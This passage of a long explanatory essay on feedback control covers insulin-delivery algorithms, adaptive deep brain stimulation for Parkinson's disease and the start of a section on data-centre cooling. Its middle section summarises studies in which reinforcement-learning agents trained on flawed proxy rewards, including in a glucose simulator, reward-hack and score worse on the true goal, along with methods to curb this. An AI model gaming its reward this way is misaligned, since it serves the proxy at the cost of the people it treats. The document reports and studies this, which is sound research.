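| B (larger) | 120, 90, 65 | 2,525 | 24,350 |

With the simple cost, the controller chooses B, which takes the person's glucose to 65, below the usual low-glucose threshold of 70. With the weighted cost, it chooses A, and any weight above about 2.3 would have had the same effect. The weight reflects the judgement that low glucose is more dangerous than high glucose. Glucose data can't determine the weight, because it depends on how much high glucose a person or a doctor will accept to avoid a low.

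Published controllers make this judgement in different ways. The cost in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* penalises predicted values below 70 more heavily than values above 180, and adds penalties for large doses and for sudden changes in dose. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* uses a simpler cost for suggesting a correction two hours after a meal:

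cost = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × (dose)²

This formula penalizes glucose levels of 80 and 160 mg/dL equally, so only its second term makes dosing more cautious. That term is small, since a dose of 5 units adds 250 to the total, about as much as a glucose error of 16 mg/dL.

Other controllers aim for a zone instead of a single value. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes one with a zone of 90–120 mg/dL by day and 100–120 at night. If the cost function in the example counts only departures from the daytime zone, A scores 3,500 and B scores 625 before any weighting. A weight of 3 on low values raises B's score to 1,875, which is still lower than A's, so B wins. With a single target of 110, the same weight would have made A win, so the effect of a weight depends heavily on the shape of the target. The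 zone controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* also penalises fast changes in glucose, and it penalises glucose that stays high more than glucose that is climbing steeply.

All of this is the inner loop, and some systems add an adaptation loop that re-estimates the person's response to insulin. CamAPS HX, a Cambridge system that needs no meal entries, calculates both insulin sensitivity and how long insulin stays active, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*.

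### When the numbers and the patient disagree

Sleeping on a glucose sensor squeezes the tissue around it, which can make the reading drop far below the true glucose level. The controller then reduces or stops the insulin, and the person's real glucose rises. The log shows a low that the system handled promptly, so the error is hard to detect from the system's own records, as with the lamp beside the thermostat. A sensor that reads too high is more dangerous, because the controller responds with insulin the person doesn't need.

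Working muscles take up more sugar, so a lunchtime insulin dose that suits an afternoon at a desk may be far too much for a bicycle ride. By the time the sensor shows glucose falling, stopping the pump may not be enough. Users can prepare by setting a higher temporary target, but they have to remember to do it. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of patient-built systems, note that announcing exercise becomes harder to remember when users no longer announce meals, and that the extra step can put people off exercising. They also observe that the systems do better when people eat smaller, less frequent meals with less carbohydrate. A good glucose record may therefore partly reflect habits that the user has changed to suit the controller.

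When a user doesn't announce a meal, the controller can detect it only once glucose is already rising, and the insulin it delivers takes effect even later. The controller has to increase insulin sharply and then cut back quickly, or the late insulin will cause low blood glucose. A more sensitive meal detector will misclassify more sensor noise as meals. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* found that more aggressive detection does not consistently improve glucose control. Such detection may cause more episodes of low blood glucose if the system doesn't limit its response to false alarms.

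Trials usually summarise glucose control as time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. The measure is easy to understand and compare, but it ignores how far glucose goes outside the range and in which direction. Suppose two people each spend 70% of the day in range. If one spends the rest at 190, while the other spends 20% at 300 and 10% at 50, the second is in far more danger. A controller built only to maximise time in range would also gain nothing by lowering someone's glucose from 300 to 200. Most trials therefore report time below 70 or below 54 separately.

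### Who chooses the settings

A typical controller needs values for the background insulin rate, the amount of insulin that covers a gram of carbohydrate, the amount one unit lowers glucose, and the target glucose level. Commercial systems differ in how many of these the user or doctor can change. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, is among those that allow the fewest changes. It starts from the user's body weight and calculates doses itself. The user does not count carbohydrates and only announces whether a meal is usual, larger than usual or smaller than usual for that time of day. In a trial that *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* summarises, 165 children and adolescents used either the iLet or standard care for 13 weeks, and the iLet increased time with glucose in range by 10 percentage points.

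Simpler meal entries can worsen glucose control. The same review describes a randomised trial of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G in which adolescents either counted carbohydrates or picked one of three fixed meal sizes. Those who counted spent 80.3% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.5% for those who picked a size, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. But an adolescent who finds counting too tedious may enter nothing at all, and the fixed sizes may well be better than that.

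People with diabetes and their families built their own automated insulin delivery systems years before companies sold any. They called their movement #WeAreNotWaiting and published the code. Their OpenAPS algorithm first ran on small home-assembled computers and later on phones, in apps such as AndroidAPS and Trio. Another app, Loop, uses its own algorithm. OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, according to Lal and colleagues, and users can read the code to see what each one does.

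That freedom requires knowledge that few people have, even among doctors, and users learn much of it from each other. In the interview study *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an Australian woman describes her sensitivity setting, which is the drop in glucose, in mmol/L, that the system expects from one unit of insulin. She left it at 5 until other women told her that they used 9 or more. When she tried 9, which cut the dose for a given glucose excess by almost half, her glucose trace went flat. A mistaken tip of the same size in the other direction would have nearly doubled the dose.

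Volunteers also provide most of the support for the patient-built systems. Lal and colleagues nevertheless judge these systems safe and effective, citing a 2022 randomised trial of OpenAPS by Burnside and colleagues and several studies of everyday use. Their conclusion calls for some caution because Dana Lewis, who co-wrote the review, lists OpenAPS as her affiliation, and people who choose such a system may be unusually attentive to their diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared Tidepool Loop, an algorithm that came out of the movement, but individual users can still change their own versions without asking a regulator.

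### Carbohydrates that nobody ate

Some users get more insulin by entering food they have not eaten. If a system gives one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a user who thinks it is giving too little can get two more units by entering 20 grams. In the menstrual-cycle study, a woman who used AndroidAPS called these entries "fake carbs" and said they made the program react "a little more aggressively".

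This looks like specification gaming with the roles reversed, because the person exploits the controller's rule. It also works as an unofficial override. This woman had one of the most adjustable systems in existence and had already changed her profile, including the sensitivity setting, without success, so her case can't be blamed on too few settings, though users who can't ask for more insulin directly do have a reason to invent a meal. CamAPS HX lets users ask for more insulin without inventing a meal, through a "Boost" function that makes the algorithm dose more strongly. Its "Ease Off" function does the opposite.

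It is unclear how common the practice is. *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared the carbohydrates that 29 children and young adults entered into a MiniMed 780G with their three-day weighed food diaries. The two agreed before the automatic mode began. Three months later, the participants entered 220.9 grams a day but recorded eating 184.7. At six months, they entered 230.1 grams and recorded 184.3, so the entries exceeded the diaries by about 25%.

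Deliberate false entries would produce this pattern, but so would snacks missing from the diaries or miscounting. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites a study in which people overestimated 49% of meals with less than 30 grams of carbohydrate and underestimated 64% of those with 60 grams or more. But random errors of this kind would not obviously raise the daily total, and the gap appeared only after the controller took over, so deliberate entries are plausible for at least some of the 29.

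The controller may offset part of the extra dose. In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, overestimating a 45-gram meal raised the median dose from 4.8 to 8.4 units. The controller, which could also deliver glucagon, then gave a median of 4.3 units of background insulin instead of 5.7. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. By these medians, the controller offset about 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units. A user who notices this may enter a larger invented meal next time.

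False entries also record meals that never happened, which may lead a doctor to change the wrong setting. The patient-built systems do not adapt to meal announcements, so a false entry distorts only their current predictions. A system that learned its meal doses from past entries could underestimate how much insulin the person needs per gram of carbohydrate and give too little for a real meal.

### Results without meal entries

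A controller that worked without meal entries would remove this source of error. In January 2026 Lal and colleagues reported that no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal entries, so people who wanted this outside a trial had to use OpenAPS. Its algorithm gives small, frequent extra doses of insulin when glucose rises unexpectedly and cuts the background rate to compensate.

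In Pancreas4ALL, one of two trials of the method, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days with exact carbohydrate entries, three with rough meal announcements and three with no announcements. Average time in range stayed between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. A supervised trial this small and short can show that the method is feasible, but it cannot rule out a meaningful difference between the conditions.

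CLOSE-IT was longer and closer to ordinary life. Adults used the system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and then half of them stopped announcing meals for another 12 weeks. Those who stopped ended with 66% of their time in range, compared with 69% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, with an uncertainty range from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better for those who stopped. This met the trial's criterion for judging that going without announcements was no worse than announcing. The result is preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Both groups also had weeks of experience with a system set up for them, which a new user would lack.

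The measured benefit of automated insulin delivery depends as much on the comparison treatment as on the controller. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* found clear gains for automatic meal detection over treatment without automation, but mixed results against hybrid systems. CamAPS HX did well against treatment without automation. In one trial from *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of their time in the target glucose range with CamAPS HX and 37.7% with conventional insulin therapy. They used about the same total amount of insulin in both periods, so the improvement must have come largely from the timing of the doses. One person had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

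### Training controllers on a flawed reward

The controllers described so far follow a rule that engineers wrote, even where the settings adapt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead used reinforcement learning in four simulators: highway traffic, the response to COVID-19, an Atari game and blood glucose. They deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In some simulators they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

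More capable agents tended to earn more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some level of capability. For example, in the traffic simulator, the flawed reward was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while large ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping it kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases, so checking only that correlation would have given a designer little warning.

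The glucose case was one of the five, but it did not show the sudden drop. The agent saw the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose a new dose every five minutes. Training rewarded it for lowering a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, while the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the expected cost rose. At those prices, preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units.

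In the simulation, the more capable agents protected patients better but made treatment more expensive, so the result does not show a learned controller harming its patients. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Such patients exist, but many doctors would say that the training goal was the right one and should also have been used to score the agents.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with the roles exchanged. Their true reward was the patient's health and their proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. They define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Their base policy for glucose imitated a PID controller that experts had tuned.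 These are the median true rewards, in thousands, from five training runs each:

| Controller | True reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Cost proxy, with a penalty for choosing different doses | −74.8 |
| Cost proxy, with a penalty for reaching different situations | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

The agent trained on cost alone did about eight times worse than the base policy. A common remedy, which designers also use when they train chatbots, is to penalise the agent for choosing actions that the base policy would rarely choose. Here it prevented most of the damage but did not improve on the base policy. Such a penalty is hard to tune, because slightly too little insulin at every step looks harmless each time and can still carry glucose far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised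 the agent for how often it reached combinations of condition and dose that were rare under the base policy. The agent maximised

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations departs from the base policy's. The theory sets λ at σ√(1 − r²), with σ the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r its correlation with the true reward. A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty. To see the effect, divide all glucose levels into just two ranges. If the agent spends an extra 9% of its time in a range where the base policy spends half its time, √χ² is 0.18. If the base policy spends only 1% of its time there, the same shift gives 0.90.

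The improvement from −72.6 to −47.6 is most of what training on the true reward achieved, but it probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer would not have. Liu and colleagues train against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their method needs a neural network to recognise situations that the base policy never reached. The network found none in the glucose simulator, and they concede that it may have missed rare events. This is a serious gap for insulin delivery because severe low blood glucose is a rare event.

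Another approach is to correct the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with the cost proxy in the same simulator and learned a correction to it from preferences between pairs of complete runs, one from the trained agent and one from a reference policy. This worked better than learning a reward from scratch, but the preferences came from the simulator's true reward, not from doctors or patients. When they trained an agent on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, its results in the glucose task eventually got worse.

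### Learned controllers and unfamiliar patients

Even with a well-chosen reward, a policy that is safe for some patients may be unsafe for others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight training methods designed to respect safety limits, using simulated patients from three age groups and with three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. The trained policies recommended insulin doses and meals, which the patients did not always accept. Many policies that stayed within their limits on the training patients broke them on new ones.

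Part of the reason is how these methods state the limit. They require the total penalty for unsafe outcomes, averaged over the training conditions, to stay below a threshold. If the limit were an average of 1% of time with dangerously low glucose, a policy could meet it even if one patient in ten spent 10% of the time that low and the others spent none. The average also doesn't cover patients whose bodies respond to insulin in ways the training never included.

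Kwon and colleagues added a shield, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations as the system runs. It fits a glucose model to the individual patient from recent data, predicts the result of each likely action, and lowers the probability of actions predicted to cause unsafe glucose levels. This raised time in range by 13–14% for strong training methods. The shield is mostly a penalty rather than a constraint, because risky actions can still be selected. The exception is a fixed rule that blocks all insulin and calls for sugar when glucose is below 60 mg/dL.

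Kwon and colleagues switched off the predictive check for glucose levels between 60 and 80 mg/dL and let the original policy decide. Small errors in the model had made the shield overreact in that range, repeatedly calling for sugar when it wasn't needed. The range includes levels from 60 to 70 mg/dL, which are below the threshold for low glucose.

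## Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys the nerve cells that supply dopamine to the brain regions controlling movement. People with the disease become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor. The drug levodopa replaces the missing dopamine, but each dose wears off after a few hours. The slowness and stiffness then return, which neurologists call the off state. Too much dopamine can cause dyskinesia, movements that patients cannot control.

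In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, often in a small region called the subthalamic nucleus, and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Neuromodulation in Neurodegenerative Disease* (Calderone, Latella and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most effective surgical treatment for movement symptoms that drugs no longer control, though the operation can cause infection and bleeding. Conventional stimulation is open-loop and delivers the same current day and night. A current that suits a patient whose levodopa has worn off may be too strong an hour later, when the next dose is working.

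An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity through its electrodes. Groups of nerve cells in the subthalamic nucleus tend to fire in rhythm, and the rhythm between 13 and 30 cycles per second, the beta band, is usually stronger when a patient is slow and stiff. Both levodopa and stimulation weaken it. The device measures the strength of this rhythm, called beta power, and raises or lowers the current accordingly. It has no sensor for stiffness, so it uses beta power as a proxy, whereas an insulin pump's sensor measures glucose, the quantity the pump is supposed to control.

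### Two rules for setting the current

A neurologist first sets a lower and an upper limit on the current. The lower limit should not cause dyskinesia while levodopa is working, and the upper limit should relieve symptoms in the off state. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed a commercial device for eight patients at a Berlin hospital. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation and kept the same electrode contact, the limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps (mA). Their constant current had averaged 2.04 mA, so the device made fairly small changes around a dose that already worked.

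The single-threshold rule raises the current when beta power is above a threshold and lowers it when beta power is below. It acts fast enough to shorten beta bursts that last more than half a second. The dual-threshold rule raises the current when beta power is above an upper threshold, lowers it when beta power is below a lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between. It adjusts over minutes, so it follows the slower rise and fall of levodopa.

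*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), gives typical starting points for the thresholds. The single threshold is halfway between the patient's baseline and peak beta power, and the dual thresholds are a fifth of the way in from each end of that range. If beta power ranges from 100 to 600 in the device's units, the single threshold is 350 and the dual thresholds are 200 and 500.

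The following invented trace uses those thresholds, with current limits of 1.7 and 2.3 mA. The single-threshold device switches between the limits, while the dual-threshold device starts at 2.0 mA and changes the current in steps of up to 0.2 mA.

| Reading | Beta power | Single threshold (mA) | Dual threshold (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 550 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 520 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
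| 4 | 340 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 360 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 180 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 150 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Beta power hardly changes between readings 4 and 5, but the single-threshold device goes from its lowest current to its highest, while the dual-threshold device keeps its current the same. At reading 3, the dual-threshold rule would set the current to 2.4 mA, but the upper limit holds it at 2.3 mA. The dual-threshold device's current also depends on earlier readings, so it delivers more at reading 4 than at reading 1, although beta power is lower.

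The approved device follows fixed rules like these and does not learn. In April 2026, Koeglsperger and colleagues still listed AI-driven control among the field's longer-term goals. The word "adaptive" is a little misleading, because the device adjusts the current automatically but the thresholds and limits stay where the neurologist set them until the next appointment. It is the neurologist who reviews the recordings and adapts the rule. Some confusion comes from research that uses machine learning to choose which brain signal a device should follow, even though the device then runs a preset rule.

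### How beta power misleads the device

Some patients have too little beta activity for a device to follow. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, studies have found a usable signal in 78% to 95% of patients off medication, but one study that recorded during surgery found it on both sides of the brain in only 47% of 91 patients. The gap comes partly from differing definitions and partly from the operation, which temporarily suppresses beta activity. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting about a month after surgery before switching on adaptive control.

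Even a clear beta signal tracks only some symptoms. Beta power follows slowness and, less closely, stiffness, but it is a poor guide to tremor and has no consistent relationship with mood or sleep quality. Across patients, it explains 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms. The device instead compares a patient's current beta power with the same patient's earlier beta power, which may be more informative.

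Beta power also drops during sleep, so the device lowers the current. This is usually harmless at night, but if beta power stays below the upper threshold after the patient wakes, the current stays low too. Prolonged off periods in the morning were among the problems that led Busch and colleagues to change the settings. They lowered the upper threshold so that a smaller rise in beta power would bring the current back up.

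A patient who had long championed the technology describes a similar failure in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks, his device failed to pick up a strong enough beta signal and often dropped to the lowest current his clinicians allowed, a setting suited to sleep. The rule was working as written, but it could not distinguish whether the signal was weak because he was well or because the recording was poor.

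Movement causes the opposite error. Walking and dyskinesia can produce electrical artefacts that the device counts as beta power. Suppose the patient in the invented trace has dyskinesia and a true beta power of 150, and movement adds 400. The device registers 550 and raises the current when it should lower it. The extra current can worsen the dyskinesia, which adds more artefact, and only the upper limit on the current stops this escalation.

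Four of the eight patients studied by Busch and colleagues had dyskinetic periods even though the current seemed to be adapting properly, and the researchers had to consider whether artefacts were the cause. In one of the four, a test in the clinic confirmed that artefacts caused most of the rise in signal during walking. They switched to recording from the side of the brain with fewer artefacts, lowered the upper current limit and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding to a high reading. However, a longer wait also delays the response to real symptoms, and recording from one side assumes that the two sides change together. Serrao, Caffi and colleagues, in *Motor outcomes and network effects of adaptive deep brain stimulation programming*, call the coupling between the two sides a critical determinant of whether such stimulation is appropriate.

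Stimulation interferes with the recording in two ways. Its electrical pulses are several times larger than the brain signals, so the device has to filter out the pulses. Stimulation also suppresses the beta rhythm, which can hide changes the device needs to detect. A mid-range reading may mean that the patient is doing well, or that the current is suppressing a rhythm that would otherwise be high.

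Finally, thresholds may stop working over time. At the first follow-up visit, Busch and colleagues found the current stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. In one patient, the current on the right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the researchers raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. In 3 of the 16 hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days, so no fixed pair of thresholds worked for long.

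### A small blinded trial with a different signal

Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, San Francisco, avoided some of these problems by using patients' brain recordings to choose the signal. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* reports on four men whose symptoms still fluctuated under conventional treatment. Besides the usual electrodes, the patients had electrodes on the surface of the brain and an investigational stimulator. The team searched recordings made during stimulation for the signal that best predicted each man's remaining symptoms. In all four it was gamma, a faster rhythm that locks on to half the stimulation frequency and is strong when dopamine is high. The rule was therefore reversed, and the device lowered the current when the signal was strong.

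Beta power did poorly in the same search. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on three patients, describes the expected beta peaks in four of five hemispheres with stimulation and medication off. With stimulation on, beta power reliably followed symptoms at home in only one hemisphere. Adding beta power to gamma improved prediction accuracy from 0.75 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

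The trial compared adaptive stimulation with a constant current that specialists had spent months optimising. Each man received both treatments for about a month in total, in randomly ordered blocks of two to seven days, and was not told which was on. Each had named his most bothersome symptom beforehand, and the team also tracked a symptom of the opposite kind, so that the device could not appear to succeed by replacing slowness with dyskinesia. Adaptive stimulation reduced the most bothersome symptom by about half, and quality of life improved. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) adds that the treatment caused no unwanted side effects and did not worsen mood or sleep.

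The blinding was imperfect. Three of the four men could often guess when adaptive stimulation was on because they felt better, according to epocrates' *Adaptive deep brain stimulation shows promise for treating Parkinson's symptoms*. Wrist-worn monitors partly guard against wishful reporting, and they confirmed that movement fluctuated less in the two patients in the earlier report whose symptoms they could measure. Four men, chosen for their remaining symptoms, are too few to show how the average patient would do.

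The gamma rule raised the current during sleep because gamma fades at night and the device responded as it would to a lack of dopamine. In the first three patients, the device spent 96% of the night at the higher current and delivered about 36% more energy than constant stimulation. A beta rule would probably have lowered the current. Neither signal distinguishes sleep from a change in the disease, so the choice of signal determines whether a sleeping patient gets too much current or too little.

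### The ADAPT-PD trial and approval

The evidence for the commercial device comes mainly from ADAPT-PD, a trial of the beta rules in a system made by Medtronic. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on constant stimulation. After a period of adjustment, 40 tried the dual-threshold rule and 35 the single-threshold rule. The 30 who tolerated both used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which one they were using. But everyone knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, so the trial's comparison of the two rules is much more reliable than its comparison of either rule with constant stimulation.

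Patients recorded in diaries how long each day their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. The main test required at least half of them to keep their loss of this good time within a limit, which the investigators retrospectively set at just under two hours a day. 91% of patients stayed within the limit with the dual threshold and 79% with the single threshold. A patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would have counted as a success, so these percentages are weak evidence of benefit.

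The changes in good time are more informative. Bronte-Stewart reported in a conference abstract that good time rose by an average of 1.4 hours a day with the dual threshold and 0.6 hours with the single threshold. The standard deviations were 3.0 and 3.6 hours, so individual results varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who did better with the dual threshold than with constant stimulation and 13 who did worse. With the single threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. They note that reprogramming a conventional stimulator can bring similar gains, and that starting deep brain stimulation often adds three to five hours a day.

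All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and no serious problems with the device occurred during about ten months of follow-up. Of the 45 people who entered follow-up, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation, but about a third of the original 68 had already dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or had too weak a signal. During follow-up, 63% of patients reported better movement and 45% reported fewer side effects, while their quality-of-life scores did not change.

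The trial also weakened the argument that adaptive stimulation saves battery power. In the first test of a beta-triggered device, Little and colleagues treated eight patients for a short time through wires that still ran outside the body. *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* reports that movement scores improved by 49.7%, against 30.5% with constant stimulation, with the current on for 56% less time. In ADAPT-PD, the energy delivered fell by only 11% to 13%, and sensing can raise a device's power use by up to 15%. With gamma control, the San Francisco patients received more energy while awake in five of six hemispheres.

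The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's system in February 2025, seven months before the trial appeared in a journal. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* calls this the first commercial approval of closed-loop deep brain stimulation for movement disorders. Many patients cannot simply switch to closed-loop stimulation, because several widely used stimulators from other manufacturers cannot sense brain activity.

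Results since then have been encouraging but small. Busch and colleagues' patients rated their well-being several times a day for about two weeks on each kind of stimulation. The average rating rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points with adaptive stimulation, and the improvement was statistically significant within three of the seven patients who completed the programming. The patients knew which treatment they were getting. Two weeks after the study, six of the original eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Of the other two, one had few symptoms left to treat and found the extra visits too burdensome, and one went back because walking had not improved.

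Walking may need a different kind of rule, one that times stimulation to the phases of each step. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 trial, tested this approach in five patients. The three who went on to a blinded comparison at home had fewer falls with it than with constant stimulation. The best signal and the best place to record it differed from patient to patient. Doris Wang, a neurosurgeon on the team, said in the New Atlas article *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* that practical devices would have to find and adapt to each person's signals with little help from a clinician. Such a device would revise its own rule, which is the neurologist's job in today's approved system.

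### What clinicians and patients can change

Clinicians have most of the control. They choose the electrode contacts, the exact frequency to follow, the thresholds, the current limits and how long a signal must last before the device reacts. They can also return the patient to constant stimulation, which Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend as the default whenever the signal is unreliable. They can watch beta power and stimulation current live in the clinic, or review ten-minute averages recorded over weeks while the patient was at home.

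Like the thermostat's log, these records may not show that a reading is false, such as one caused by walking. Patients can give the clinician a second source of information by marking the times when they feel stiff or have dyskinesia. Busch and colleagues also advise patients not to change the current or switch programmes by hand during the preparatory recording, because this makes the record harder to interpret. The patient temporarily gives up a form of override so that the clinician can write a better rule.

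Busch and colleagues' patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits, and one needed 13. Between visits, a patient whose device is working badly has to rely on the controls available at home. *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (Marks, 2024) reports that users of the San Francisco research device could leave the adaptive mode or turn off stimulation with a hand-held controller. If the fault is in the sensing, leaving the adaptive mode is more useful, because turning off stimulation also takes away the treatment.

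### Agency when the device acts on the brain

A switch is useful only if the user realises when to press it. People in a cold room can feel the cold whatever the thermostat displays, but a brain stimulator acts on the organ its user needs to notice that something is wrong, and the user may not feel it. None of the first three San Francisco patients reported sensing any change in stimulation, even though the current rose and fell throughout the day.

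Rainey and Erden (2020) argue in *Correcting the Brain?* that closed-loop stimulation threatens the user's agency. The device maintains a brain state that somebody chose when they calibrated it. Because brain states shape what a person thinks and wants, that choice goes on influencing the user's judgement, including any judgement about whether to continue stimulation. A user whose device steadily supports the original decision may therefore find it harder to have second thoughts. Rainey and Erden also think it could become unclear whether the person or the device is responsible for an action.

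They exempt ordinary stimulation for Parkinson's disease, since the user can often adjust it and turn it off. Adaptive stimulation falls between the two. Nobody approves the individual changes, but the patient may be able to stop them. The clinician has also usually tested currents near both limits while the patient was awake and able to describe the effects. If the range is half a milliamp wide and the patient was comfortable at both ends, the device is unlikely to produce effects the patient hasn't already felt.

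The reply to Rainey and Erden is that the disease had already taken away much of the patient's agency. Someone who cannot get up from a chair, or whose arm moves when they want it still, has lost control of their own movements, and a device that relieves those symptoms lets them act on their decisions again. On this view, it hardly matters that patients don't notice the current changing, since they don't notice most of the adjustments their nervous system makes either. Patients' preferences give this view some support. About 45% of those in ADAPT-PD preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it, and Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that some may have felt more confident or more in control.

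Preference is weak evidence on this question, though, because a user whose wants had been subtly changed by a device might well choose to keep it. Other checks are possible in Parkinson's disease, since a wrist monitor can record whether the person is moving better and a relative can see it. The patient who wrote about his failing device also noticed the problem easily, because his treatment had dropped to a level meant for sleep. His complaint is about a more practical kind of control, as the device kept within limits that were set at his last clinic visit and no longer suited his days.

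Adaptive stimulation is harder to use for psychiatric conditions. Conventional deep brain stimulation already has US approval for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers are working on closed-loop versions for depression. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*, Kachhadia, Sibhai and colleagues (2025) warn of unintended changes in mood or personality and ask how anyone can give informed consent to a system that will keep adjusting itself. People also agree less about what the treatment should aim for. Almost everyone wants less stiffness, but a device that treats low mood needs a rule for telling illness from grief. Rainey and Erden also object to treating a departure from the typical brain as a fault to correct.

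Relieving symptoms could restore agency in depression as well, perhaps more than in Parkinson's disease, since severe depression can make it almost impossible to decide or begin anything. But the main measure of success is the patient's own report, which the device may have altered. Koeglsperger and colleagues propose using patients' symptom ratings to help control Parkinson's stimulators, which would give patients a regular say in how the device behaves. In a device for depression, those ratings would depend on the mood that the stimulation was adjusting.

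## Reinforcement learning for data-centre cooling

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove day and night. Pumps usually carry cold water to units that cool the air in the server rooms. The warmed water then goes to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Cooling takes about 30–40% of the electricity in a large data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

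The goal of data-centre cooling is to use as little energy as possible without letting the servers overheat. This is easier to specify than relief from depression, because meters and thermometers can measure energy use and temperature. Achieving it is difficult because the cooling machines affect one another. For example, running the cooling towers harder takes more power but lets the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the heat load and the number of machines running. Most plants follow fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience, and no set of rules is close to optimal in every combination of conditions.

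### From advice to direct control

Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, began with software that only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could check its recommendations against the plant's limits.

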